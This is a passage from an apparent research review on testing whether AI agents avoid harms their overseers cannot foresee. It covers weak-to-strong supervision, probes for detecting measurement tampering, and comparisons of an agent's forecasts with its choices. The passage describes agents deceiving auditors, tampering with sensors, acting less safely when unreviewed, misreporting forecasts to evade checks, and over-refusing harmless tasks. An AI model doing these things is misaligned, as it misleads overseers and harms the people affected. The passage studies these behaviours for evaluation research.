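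Two methods reached 0.93 and 0.91 on the diamond data. Both train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The better one trains its probe on examples in which the measurements disagree. If the vault prints "Diamond" but has no shine, something has probably interfered with it, so the probe can learn to detect tampering from these failed attempts. It can then recognise the attempts in which every instrument wrongly indicated a diamond.

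The results on the other datasets were worse. One consists of stories about an AI that must hit a profit target and sometimes deceives the auditor instead. Probes trained only on the trusted stories, which people can check, scored clearly below 0.5 on the untrusted ones, so they tended to rate fake successes above real ones. On a dataset of short programs with test cases, no method beat the simple baselines. The tampering was also fairly tame, because Roger and colleagues generated it themselves. They propose training an AI that has an incentive to tamper as a next step.

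The best method would probably not help the town much. An AI that tries to fool three instruments sometimes fails to fool one, which leaves inconsistent readings to learn from. Treatment A involves no deception, and if all the engineers' instruments miss the by-product, their readings agree. The method is better suited to catching an agent that conceals harm than to testing whether an agent avoids harm that everyone else has overlooked.

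### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Experiments with human overseers are slow. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the human with a small language model, so anyone with two models of different sizes can run the test. They first trained the small model on correct answers to a task. This weak supervisor then labeled new examples, with some mistakes. They trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, and another copy of the larger model on correct answers. The second copy's score, the ceiling, represents what the larger model can do with perfect supervision.

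They measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it does as well as if every label had been correct. An experiment by Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, provides an example. The task was to say whether a proposed answer to a science question was right. The small model GPT-2 scored 64.7%. Qwen-14B, a much larger model, scored 77.9% after training on GPT-2's labels and 93.4% after training on correct ones. Therefore

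PGR = (77.9 − 64.7) / (93.4 − 64.7) = 13.2 / 28.7 ≈ 0.46

The student recovered 46% of the gap even though about a third of its supervisor's answers were wrong.

Burns and colleagues found much the same on a range of language tasks, where GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. They then trained the student on a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current yes-or-no answer, usually in equal parts. This makes it easier for a confident student to keep its answer when the supervisor's label differs, and it raised the PGR to nearly 80%. Students did far worse at reward modelling, or predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, which is probably the task in the study closest to judging harm.

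Later work makes the 80% figure look less general. The research group EleutherAI tried several ways to improve on the basic method, and only a variant of this confidence term showed possible signs of consistent improvement. Lang and colleagues applied the confidence term to yes-or-no questions about a passage, with GPT-2 as supervisor. The student scored 62.2%, below GPT-2's own 64.9%, for a PGR of −0.11. With a better supervisor, the PGR was 0.33. A likely reason is that the term reinforces the student's existing predictions, including the wrong ones.

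Lang and colleagues' own method trains a classifier to predict whether the student can answer a question correctly. The method uses the student's own label where the student probably can, and a refined version of the supervisor's label elsewhere. This raised the PGR to 0.65 on science questions, but it reached only 0.15 on the yes-or-no questions. The equivalent in the town would be an agent that ignores the engineers' labels whenever a classifier predicts that its own are better. The town would want this for treatment A, but the engineers could train the classifier only on cases with known answers and could not check its predictions on the rest.

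Burns and colleagues point out two differences between their set-up and people supervising a superhuman model, and both make the results look better than they should for hidden harms. First, their student models had probably learned little about how small models make mistakes, so those mistakes were hard to copy. Future models will have learned a great deal about how people judge things, which will make it easier for them to give answers that people approve of. Second, the student models were trained on text from people who could do these tasks, so they had already seen similar correct answers. No text describes a harm that nobody has foreseen, so a model would have to work it out, and such knowledge may be harder to draw out.

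### When students copy their supervisors' mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student that scores 60% can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that scores 70%. Its explanation is that the two know different things, so the student can add some of the teacher's knowledge to its own. This is mildly encouraging for cases in the foresight gap. But the student has to keep its own knowledge during training, and whether it does depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes.

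Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, but systematic ones do not. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in a mathematical model with biased weak labels, none of the several existing training strategies it examines meets its criteria for success. A student trained directly on the weak labels does not converge on the truth, however many labels there are. The paper's own proposal does better in theory but is impractical to implement.

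*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives that a weak supervisor's mistakes hold the strong student back when they involve patterns that the student represents prominently and the supervisor does not. The engineers' neglect of slow-acting by-products could easily be such a mistake, since the agent may have a clear concept of these by-products that the engineers lack.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the experiment on safety labels. The supervisor, a model with about one billion parameters, labelled which of two replies was less harmful or more helpful. The students trained on these labels were built from 471 snapshots of two models with about seven billion parameters, saved at different points in pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text). Students built from the earliest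 snapshots did worse than the supervisor. Those built from later snapshots did better than it, until scores levelled off and fluctuated.

Yao and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how far the student ends up from the truth, in a simplified model of training. As training goes on, the limit on the expected squared distance moves from its starting value towards

7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

δ is the size of each training step, G caps the random noise in the updates, μ measures how strongly the training task pulls the student towards the truth, and φ is the supervisor's systematic bias. Smaller steps shrink the first term but don't change the second, so more careful training on the same labels doesn't remove the effect of the bias. This is only an upper limit, so a student could do better. In the simulations, though, the error flattened out, and after very long training it moved slowly back towards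 the supervisor's level.

An earlier study, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), used harmlessness labels with small models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. It also attributes the limits to the quality of the supervisor and to training too long on its labels. Stopping early seems to help because students learn the useful part of the supervision before they learn the supervisor's quirks.

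In both studies, "harm" means something a reader can see. The ground truth is a dataset's record of which reply is less harmful, and the supervisor is just a poor judge of it. A student that beats its supervisor has moved closer to a better judge's opinion, but an agent that tracks the approval of good judges would do the same.

In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) removed the safety training from four small models, retrained them on the verdicts of automated classifiers, and reported a 12.41% improvement in safety. They measured the improvement with other classifiers, not against held-back ground truth, so the models may have corrected the mistakes of the classifiers that trained them or just learned mistakes that all the classifiers share.

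Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that filtering out incorrect labels can leave a poorer set of questions, and the student then does badly on hard ones. Their two-stage method improves both the labels and the questions, and on some models it closed the whole performance gap in mathematics. If the engineers dropped every case they were unsure about, they would be left with the obvious poisons, and the agent would get little practice on cases like treatment A.

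### Describing the overseer to the model

Harris and colleagues' arithmetic experiment used Evaluation-Conditioned Training, which keeps the faulty labels but adds a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. When the model is in use, the prompt describes a better evaluator. This method cut the share of wrong sums that the model accepted from 47.9% to 21.6%, although three of the nine runs failed. When they attached the descriptions at random, the rate was 47.6%, so the extra text alone had almost no effect.

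The reward scheme made this test hard. When the user's sum is wrong, the model receives a reward of 1 for pointing that out and s for agreeing, where s is the evaluator's suggestibility. In training, s is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5. If the model cannot see s, agreeing and correcting the user both yield an average reward of 1, so ordinary training does not push it to change. A model that can see s gets the most reward by correcting the user when s is below 1 and agreeing when it is above 1.

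At test time s is 0, so the model only has to extend a scale it has trained on, which the town cannot offer.

Harris and colleagues' other experiment is closer to the town's position. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on political writing produced for four slanted editors, two progressive and two conservative, with a description of the editor attached to each text. They then asked the model for unbiased writing, which none of the training examples had shown. It was even-handed on 64.8% of test pairs, compared with 49.8% after training on the same texts without the descriptions. The original model, given the same instruction before this training, scored 82.0%, though it also refused more often. The descriptions prevented a little under half of the drop caused by the slanted data. Closely related models wrote the training texts and graded the results, which may have made the method look better than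 it is.

Both experiments are small, with models of seven or eight billion parameters. Harris and colleagues also say a model might discount the description of an evaluator it considers implausible. For example, a model that didn't believe in an overseer who foresees every harm might go on behaving as it would for ordinary people. The researchers expect models to take such descriptions at least partly at face value, but say they are uncertain.

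### A graded test for harm

The same design could test whether a model foresees harm. Experimenters would collect actions with known consequences, ask experts who don't know the outcomes to predict them, and grade each case by the share of experts who foresee the harm. They would then train a model on the cases that most experts get right, test it on the ones that few get right, and plot how often it avoids the harm against the grade. Experts may already know the famous cases, but experimenters can make a case harder by giving them less time or withholding some of the evidence, such as chemistry reports.

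Burns and colleagues use the term "easy-to-hard generalization" for the general problem in which a supervisor can reliably label easy examples but not hard ones. None of the experiments described above sorts harms by how hard they are to label.

Suppose each case offers two options, one of them safer. The invented figures below show how often three kinds of model might pick the safer one. The harm-averse model picks it slightly less often further down the table because harms that experts miss are also harder for the model to predict.

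| Experts who foresee the harm | Harm-averse model | Model that tracks the majority of experts | Model that tracks the best-informed expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 60% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| None | 75% | 50% | 50% |

Cases in which 10% of experts foresee the harm help distinguish harm-aversion from tracking the majority. If a harm-averse model would pick the safer option 80% of the time and a majority-tracking model 50% of the time, then picking it in 16 out of 20 independent cases gives a likelihood ratio of 1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 47, in favor of harm-aversion. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the model might have ignored the harm or failed to predict it. The experimenters would need to ask the model separately what it predicted.

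A surface-matching model would also drop to 50% if the hard cases read differently from the easy ones. To distinguish it from a model that tracks the majority, some hard cases should look just like familiar poisonings and some easy ones should not.

The difficulty is in the last column. A model that imitates the best-informed expert does as well as the harm-averse model whenever at least one expert foresees the harm. The two models differ only in the bottom row, where no expert foresees it, and experimenters can fill in that row only with outcomes discovered after the experts made their predictions.

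### Whether a proxy can be validated

Bowkis and colleagues state the main objection to all of these experiments. They distinguish the true task, which is what people want an AI system to do, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to supervise. For example, people may want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, but train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty well, the agent could predict their results accurately and still design useless experiments. People can check whether skill at the proxy carries over to the true task only by evaluating the true task, and if they could do that, they would not need the proxy.

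The graded test measures whether a model avoids harms that few experts foresee, as a proxy for the true task of avoiding harms that no expert foresees. Even if the model does well on the proxy, nobody has observed its performance on the true task.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to address this problem. Researchers could learn enough about generalisation to predict when a skill will carry over, or they could get better at evaluating the true task, for instance with AI help, and then check the proxy against it. Bowkis and colleagues still recommend weakened-overseer experiments. They suggest testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can judge but novices cannot, and on research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training cutoff.

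The objection does mean that these experiments can't prove the model will avoid unforeseen harms, but it has less force against bad results. A model might predict a harm when asked, yet avoid it only at the rate of chance as soon as most experts stop seeing it. In that case, the training method has already failed on cases that people can check, so developers don't need to extrapolate to know that they shouldn't rely on it.

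Good results can also be informative if they hold across several overseers. Suppose developers train one agent on labels from schoolchildren, one on labels from chemistry students and one on labels from practising engineers, and each agent avoids harms well beyond those its own overseers can foresee. That would be good evidence that agents trained this way do not simply reproduce their labellers' judgement. It would then be reasonable to expect an agent trained by the best toxicologists to avoid some harms that the toxicologists could not foresee.

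It is hard to say how far to trust such a trend, and existing experiments suggest caution. Lang and colleagues used both GPT-2 and a stronger model as supervisors for the same student. With ordinary training, the weaker supervisor made almost no difference to the PGR on science questions (0.46 against 0.45), but it cut the PGR on yes-or-no questions from 0.18 to 0.04. A developer therefore can't assume that a trend on one task will hold on another. Trends also don't always continue smoothly. Anyone who had extrapolated from the first 15 snapshots of Pythia in Yao and colleagues' study would have concluded that students never beat their supervisors. In Harris and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, runs that differed only in their random seed followed different rules, so a trend based on a single run of each agent could be due to chance.

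Even a smooth trend across many runs would leave one alternative explanation, that the agents were imitating people better informed than their overseers. All three could do this because they learned from text that contains the knowledge of the best-informed people. Such an agent would stop avoiding harm only where human knowledge runs out, and the developers cannot grade cases beyond that point.

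## Comparing a model's own predictions with its choices

The town's engineers cannot grade the choice between treatments A and B because they don't know which is worse. The agent may be able to predict this, so in one conversation they ask it how many residents will fall seriously ill under each treatment and how bad the illness will be. In another conversation, which has no record of the first and does not mention illness, they ask the agent to choose a treatment. They repeat this for many pairs of treatments and check whether the agent avoids a treatment more often when it predicts more harm from it.

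Evaluators judge the agent's choice against its own forecast instead of an answer key. The accuracy of the forecast is a separate question. If the agent wrongly predicts that treatment B is the dangerous one and picks A, it has still avoided the harm it predicted.

### Measuring the slope

Suppose the agent predicts that a share p of residents will fall ill, with severity s. The extra harm it predicts from A is

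D = p_A × s_A − p_B × s_B

If each serious illness has severity 1 and the engineers count illnesses per 100 residents, D = 8 − 0.1 = 7.9. A logistic formula turns D into a probability of choosing B:

Pr(agent picks B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βD))

The slope β measures how strongly predicted harm affects the choice, and α covers everything else that favours B, such as price. The engineers estimate both by fitting the formula to the agent's forecasts and choices over many pairs.

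An agent with α = 0 and β = 0 chooses at random, regardless of its predictions. The harm-averse agent in the first section picked the safer treatment 90% of the time, which at D = 7.9 corresponds to a slope of about 0.28. With that slope, it would pick the safer option 64% of the time if the difference were 2 illnesses per 100, and 99% of the time if it were 16.

Suppose B costs more, so that α = −1. The agent then picks B only 77% of the time, and it is indifferent between the two when it predicts 3.6 extra illnesses per 100 from A. Its slope is still 0.28. Evaluators can therefore use the formula to distinguish an agent that weighs illness against cost from one that ignores illness, which they can't do from a single choice.

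The engineers also rate every pair themselves and sort the pairs into two groups: those where they foresee the harm that the agent predicts, and those where they see no difference between the options. They then estimate a separate slope for each group. A harm-averse agent should have about the same slope in both. An approval-tracking agent should have a positive slope for the harms that the engineers foresee and a slope near zero for the rest. As in the graded test, the engineers should also vary how closely the pairs resemble familiar poisonings, to catch a surface-matching agent.

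This comparison covers cases where no expert foresees the harm, which weakened-overseer experiments cannot grade. If the agent's forecasts are truthful, each choice of the option it forecast to be less harmful again has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 in favour of harm-aversion, even though nobody knows which option is really worse. None of the studies below makes the full comparison, but several measure parts of it.

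### How well stated forecasts predict choices

The method works only if a model's stated forecasts are related to its choices. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with a very similar formula, in which the log-odds of an action rise linearly with the log-odds of a belief. (Log-odds are the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions required a probability and others a decision.

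For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all their other answers. This suggests that the engineers could get a usable forecast from a capable agent by asking a simple question, although these tasks gave the models no obvious reason to hide their predictions. Weaker models were less consistent. For example, they often needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet.

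Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, directly estimated slopes, which measure how sharply a model's decisions change with its own risk ratings. Six models and 100 people flew a simulated drone, triaged patients and invested money, rating the risk from 0 to 100 in each task. The researchers then fitted a logistic curve relating each model's ratings to its decisions. For five of the six models, the order from most to least cautious was nearly the same in every task. The order of their slopes varied between tasks, so a model that responded sharply to risk in one task might respond weakly in another.

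The engineers therefore can't compare the slope for foreseen water pollution with the slope for unforeseen financial losses. They should use the same kind of decision in both groups, with similar wording and a similar range of predicted harm. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in 6 of 14 scenarios but not in the others, which is another reason to match the decisions.

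Another weakness of the drone task is that the models rated the danger after the flight and could have adjusted their ratings to match what they had just done. Collecting the ratings and the choices in separate conversations avoids this.

Jaipersaud and Creager's study of harmful actions that protect an assigned goal comes close to the severity half of the test. Jaipersaud and Creager asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct which of two harms was more severe, for every pair from a list of 18, and fitted a single severity scale that agreed with 98% of its answers. They ranked 14 goals by importance in the same way. Then they made the model choose, for all 252 combinations, between doing the harm and losing the goal. They predicted its preference for doing the harm with

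preference ≈ α + β_G × importance − β_H × severity

The formula explained 56% of the variation in combinations that were left out when fitting it, compared with 30% for severity alone and 23% for importance alone. The questions behind the two scales never paired a goal with a harm, so judgements from one context predicted choices in another. But the prompts described each harm as a certain result of the action, so the model only had to judge how bad it was, whereas the town's agent also has to predict it.

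### Harms that nobody points out

If nobody foresees a harm, nobody will mention it in the agent's instructions, so the agent has to notice the relevant facts itself. Models are often worse at this than at reasoning about facts someone has pointed out.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked six models to list the morally relevant features of short scenarios, and had people compare the answers with those of lay volunteers. On published scenarios, which tend to highlight what matters, every model did at least as well as the volunteers. On 12 new scenarios with morally loaded language removed, three of the six models did significantly worse than the volunteers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, and its score implies that judges would prefer its answer to the volunteer's about 41% of the time. The models were still as good as people at explaining why the features they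 had listed mattered.

These models are old, and the researchers used the best of several volunteers' answers for each scenario, which set a higher standard. Still, a test that names the possible harm may make a model look better at noticing harms than it is.

One remedy is to make the model work through the consequences before it answers. Sun and colleagues did this in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, using the 100 innocent-looking prompts written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and described in the first section. For each draft answer, a language model proposes events that might follow, then events that might follow those, and rates the likelihood and severity of each as low, medium or high. It then describes how the most likely and severe events would affect particular groups of people, and the model that wrote the draft revises its answer using that description.

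The simulated consequences improved performance on the indirect-harm prompts by over 20%. On existing safety benchmarks, the method also helped when GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and predicted the consequences, so the model could evidently predict consequences that it hadn't taken into account in its first answers. In one example, a user asks for software that detects an emissions test and adjusts the engine to pass. The model first gives instructions, then advises against it after the simulation predicts investigations and public outrage. The prompt leaves out Volkswagen's name and the year, but a model could easily recognise the scandal anyway.

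D consists of likelihood and severity, so the simulation produces a crude version of the forecast the engineers need. But it gives the model this forecast before the model decides, which improves the choice without showing what the model would have done unprompted. The set is also limited to harms that a person could recognise, because annotators checked every prompt. The simulated chains can be wrong too, and 71.6% of the errors Sun and colleagues found in them were faulty links between cause and effect.

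In a simulated mailbox, Jaipersaud and Creager also varied how much they told the model in the prompt. The model took the harmful action in 45.3% of runs when it was told that this was the only way to save its goal. The rate fell to 25.4% when the model had to infer this from open messages, and to 2.8% when it had to find the messages first, though 84% of runs in that last condition never reached a decision. These figures are weak evidence about unforeseen harm, because a model with less information was less likely to discover its reason to do harm, which was that the harmful action would save its goal.

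*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses 600 office scenarios in which an agent can see the harm only by combining facts from different screens. In one, a colleague wants a spa session for Mei Lin. According to one page, the session is in a 40 °C hot tub. According to another, Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. No page mentions a conflict. Each scenario also has a harmless version, in this case with the water at 32 °C, and a version in which the user's instruction states the danger in one sentence. The booking site's log records what the agent did.

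Six general-purpose models from Chinese developers took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. When the user stated the danger, the range fell to 1.1% to 22.0%. The models completed at least 91.8% of the harmless twins, so they were not just refusing at random. Claude and GPT models took the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs, but they left many harmless tasks undone. Claude Opus 5.5 never took the harmful action and completed 78% of the harmless twins.

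Stating a harm can change the slope substantially, as the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning show. The model failed to carry out the action in 2% of harmless tasks, 48% of tasks with an unstated danger and 98% of tasks with a danger stated by the user. In log-odds, an unstated danger raised avoidance by 3.8 and a stated one raised it by 7.7.

Careful people can see all these harms if they read the screens, so approval-tracking alone would not explain the smaller effect. But an unforeseen harm is always unstated, so if the engineers compared unforeseen harms with ones their instructions mention, they could find a much flatter slope even in a harm-averse agent. The foreseen harms in their test should therefore be ones they know about but don't mention.

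### Recognising a risk and going ahead

A model might take a harmful action because it didn't notice the harm, or it might notice and act anyway. Zhou and colleagues distinguished these cases by showing models the same pages and asking whether to proceed or stop. With reasoning turned on, the models answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and for only 9% to 15% of the harmless ones. When they acted on those pages, they carried out 18% to 51% of the harms. They had answered "stop" for more than four-fifths of the harms they carried out.

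Some agents wrote down the danger as they worked. One noted that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, called this a potential safety issue, and then confirmed the booking. In 81% to 87% of harmful runs by the newer of two DeepSeek builds, the agent stated the conflict before acting. When agents ran without reasoning, they almost never mentioned the relevant fact before acting.

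A control experiment suggests that these models' problem is broader than indifference to harm. Zhou and colleagues replaced safety limits with budget limits of the same form, such as a maximum price for a tour. When the limit appeared only on screen, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke the budget in 100% of runs without reasoning and 92.6% with it. It broke the matching safety limits less often, in 82.3% and 52.6% of runs respectively. The model seems to make poor use of most facts it reads on a screen, and somewhat better use of facts about safety.

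Where the warning appears matters more than who gives it. Without reasoning, the same model took the harmful action in 58.3% of runs when the warning was in a colleague's email, and in 14.4% when the user's instruction quoted the colleague's sentence. This may be because models give more weight to instructions. But a user who passes on a warning appears to care about the danger, and a model that tracks the user's approval would respond to that too.

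In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in 20 models. They stopped recorded agent runs just before a risky step, asked each model for its next thought and action, and had a panel of language models score the two separately. Models usually acted more safely when their thoughts identified a risk. But even when the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct spelled out the future consequences in its thoughts, about half of its actions were unsafe. When models acted unsafely, they most often hadn't recognised the risk at all. These scores are rough, since the panel agreed with people on only 68% of risk-recognition ratings and 79% of safety ratings.

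In the same study, Shang and colleagues rewrote scenarios so that nobody would review the action before it took effect. Of 86 cases in which a model had acted safely, 45 became unsafe. Some of these models may have behaved as before, because a step that is safe when someone will check it can be unsafe when nobody will. In one case, though, models that had held back from sharing customers' personal data went ahead once the user had authorised it in advance and was no longer available. The data were just as sensitive as before, so the models may have been tracking approval more than harm.

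*OpenSkillRisk* (2026), which tests agents on risky third-party add-ons, also distinguishes agents that show no awareness of a risk from those that are aware of it but go ahead anyway. It counts a warning that arrives after the damage as a failure. The same rule should apply to the town, because a warning about the illness is little use once the water is flowing.

The gap also appears in tasks that have nothing to do with harm. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model move through a small grid to fetch a key and reach a goal. In three of its failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and moved into the wall anyway. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activations and its preferences from its moves, then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given those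 beliefs and preferences. The average loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterward, although the beliefs they could read from the activations became less precise. Reasoning seems to have helped the model act on what it already knew.

A flat slope has several possible explanations. The agent may be tracking approval, it may not have combined the facts when it acted, or it may have seen the danger and continued the task anyway. All three put the residents at risk, but the engineers would need to fix each one differently. If the slope is flat for both foreseen and unforeseen harms, approval-tracking is not the likely cause.

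### When the forecast misleads

The method relies on the agent's stated forecast, which may be false. An agent that reports what the engineers would expect will say that A and B are equally safe. D is then zero, and the engineers learn nothing from the pair about how the agent responds to harm. They can't tell whether the agent predicted no illness or predicted illness and didn't report it. If it hides only the harms it intends to cause, its choices will look consistent with its stated forecasts.

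*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a check for cases with known outcomes. The model makes a forecast in one context and a decision in another. If the forecast includes all the relevant information the model has, its decision should not help predict the true outcome any further. For example, if the model reports no difference between the treatments in each of 50 well-studied pairs but picks the safer one in 40 of them, its choices evidently use information that its forecasts leave out.

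Yamin and colleagues ran this check on four models and four medical diagnosis tasks. In all 16 combinations, the decisions contained information about the true diagnosis that the forecasts lacked, though often only a little. Adding the decision to the forecast reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that passing the check doesn't prove honesty, because a sophisticated agent could misreport its belief and then act as if the report were true. Logical checks on the forecasts and readings of the model's activations can provide some independent evidence.

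Honest forecasts can also mislead if they are noisy. If random error varies as much as the true forecasts do, ordinary linear regression estimates a slope half its real size, and the logistic slope shrinks in a similar way. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) asks for each probability five times and takes the average. With that much error, averaging five forecasts would raise the estimate to five-sixths of the real slope. Harms that experts miss are probably also harder for the agent to forecast consistently, which could make a harm-averse agent look like an approval-tracking one. The engineers should therefore measure the noise in each group and correct for it.

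Alternatively, the agent may forecast consequences only when asked. It might predict the illness perfectly in the first conversation and never think about health in the second. To check this, the engineers can rerun the choice, asking the agent to forecast the consequences first. If the slope for unforeseen harms is flat without the request and steep with it, the agent can use its forecasts but doesn't make them unprompted. If the slope stays flat, the agent is ignoring a forecast it has just made. Giving the agent time to reason may help if it doesn't forecast unprompted. In Zhou and colleagues' test, reasoning cut harmful actions by the newer DeepSeek build from 70.9% to 17.5%.

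The request can also distort the result, because the agent may infer from a question about illness that the person asking cares about illness, and might avoid A for that reason alone. Zhou and colleagues measured a related effect. They copied runs at the last page before confirmation and, in one copy, asked the agent whether it should carry out the action. The question reduced harmful confirmations by only 5.3 percentage points without reasoning and 11.5 with it. A general instruction at the start to check the screen for anything unsafe reduced them by about 22 points. Both effects are large enough to distort a comparison of slopes.

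Separate conversations keep the question from influencing the choice. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* also leaves all actions and payoffs out of the forecasting prompt, so the model can't shape its forecast to justify a decision. The engineers could hide their interest in illness by also asking about taste, cost and pipe corrosion. They should include pairs in which the agent predicts no difference in harm, because an agent that has become cautious about everything will be cautious there too.

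However, the agent may reach a different forecast when it chooses a treatment from the one it gave in a separate conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. The engineers can ask for another forecast after the choice, when the question can no longer affect it. The agent might adjust that forecast to defend its choice, but if the slope is similar whether they use forecasts from before or after the choice, neither distortion is likely to be large.

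An approval-tracking agent could still pass if it expects the engineers to read its forecasts. It would predict that they will learn about the illness and condemn anyone who chose A, so it would choose B. To make this less likely, the engineers should keep the second conversation free of any sign that they will compare the choice with a forecast. They should also avoid training the agent on the result. If they penalise it for picking the option it predicted would do more harm, it can escape the penalty by choosing differently or by predicting less harm, and they can't check which it has learned to do.

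## Tests scored against outcomes learned later

Nobody can yet tell which treatment is worse, but in twelve years the town's health records will show how many residents fell ill, and anyone will be able to use them to label the agent's choice. This works for any harm that people recognise once it happens, such as the lead in Washington's water or the arsenic in Bangladesh's wells. The labels don't depend on what the overseers believed when the agent chose, so they can show that the agent was right even if every expert disagreed.

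### Scoring a forecast

Testers often grade forecasts with the Brier score. Suppose the engineers ask the agent how likely it is that more than 1% of residents will develop the illness within twelve years if the town uses treatment A. Let p be the agent's answer, and let y be 1 if this happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. If the agent gives the illness a probability of 0.9, the engineers give it 0.05, and the illness occurs, the agent scores 0.01 and the engineers score 0.9025. A forecaster who always gives a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25.

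Forecasters get the best average score by stating what they believe, but the penalty for ignoring a rare harm is small. If an event has an 8% chance, a forecast of 0.08 scores 0.0736 on average and a forecast of 0 scores 0.08 (lower is better). A tester would need roughly 180 independent cases for that difference to reach two standard errors.

Developers can also train on outcomes. In *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn risks disclosed in US companies' official filings into 6,109 yes-or-no questions, and to label each one from the company's later filings. Training the open model Qwen3-32B on these outcomes lowered its Brier score on 500 later questions from 0.238 to 0.198. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.199, and always predicting the average rate scored 0.224.

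A risk counted as real only if the company later reported it. No person judged whether a forecast sounded sensible, so the scoring did not reward the model for saying what people expected. But every question came from a risk that a company had already stated or implied, so the method left out harms that nobody foresaw.

### How well AI systems forecast

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on ordinary questions. The benchmark ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 the leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (one-sided p = 0.41). If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large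 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with p-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

The human forecasts date from 2024, so the Institute has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their predictions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in this comparison, but it also points out that an earlier model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that correlated 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had been shown. This matters for the foresight gap because a system that repeats market prices can be very accurate without foreseeing anything that people don't.

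A more recent comparison avoids the old baseline. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on 1 December that ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus outscored a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is no real evidence that either side was better (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot in the recent comparison.

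People and AI systems with equal average accuracy can still make different mistakes, in which case each will predict some harms that the other misses. Most overseers are not professional forecasters. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. The gap in forecasting ability between a good AI system and a town's engineers is therefore probably larger than the gap between the system and ten professional forecasters.

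### Forecasting the effects of an action

Most of these questions ask what will happen. To choose a treatment, the agent needs conditional forecasts of what will happen if the town uses A and if it uses B. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Forecasting experts he consulted expect gradual improvement and think AI systems are still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but would not guess how the systems compare with an average smart person. A new benchmark experiment should give a better measure within months.

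Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose towns with polluted rivers tend to choose treatment A, and the pollution makes people ill. Towns that use A will then have more illness, even if A is harmless. A forecaster who says "if a town uses A, expect more illness" will be right and score well. The harm formula in the first section instead requires a causal forecast, which compares the same town under both treatments.

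One approach is to ask the agent for many conditional forecasts. The agent predicts the illness rate for each combination of river quality, pipe age, average income and so on, and the engineers compare combinations that differ only in the treatment. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations for each treatment, which is tedious for people but easy for an AI system. Alexander says at least one company does something similar, but no studies show how well it works. The approach will fail if the list of factors omits one that matters.

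### When more capable models forecast worse

Forecasts of rapidly growing harms have a further problem. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models make worse forecasts when something grows faster and faster and may then suddenly stop. They asked each model for five figures, which the true value had a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of falling below. They scored these with

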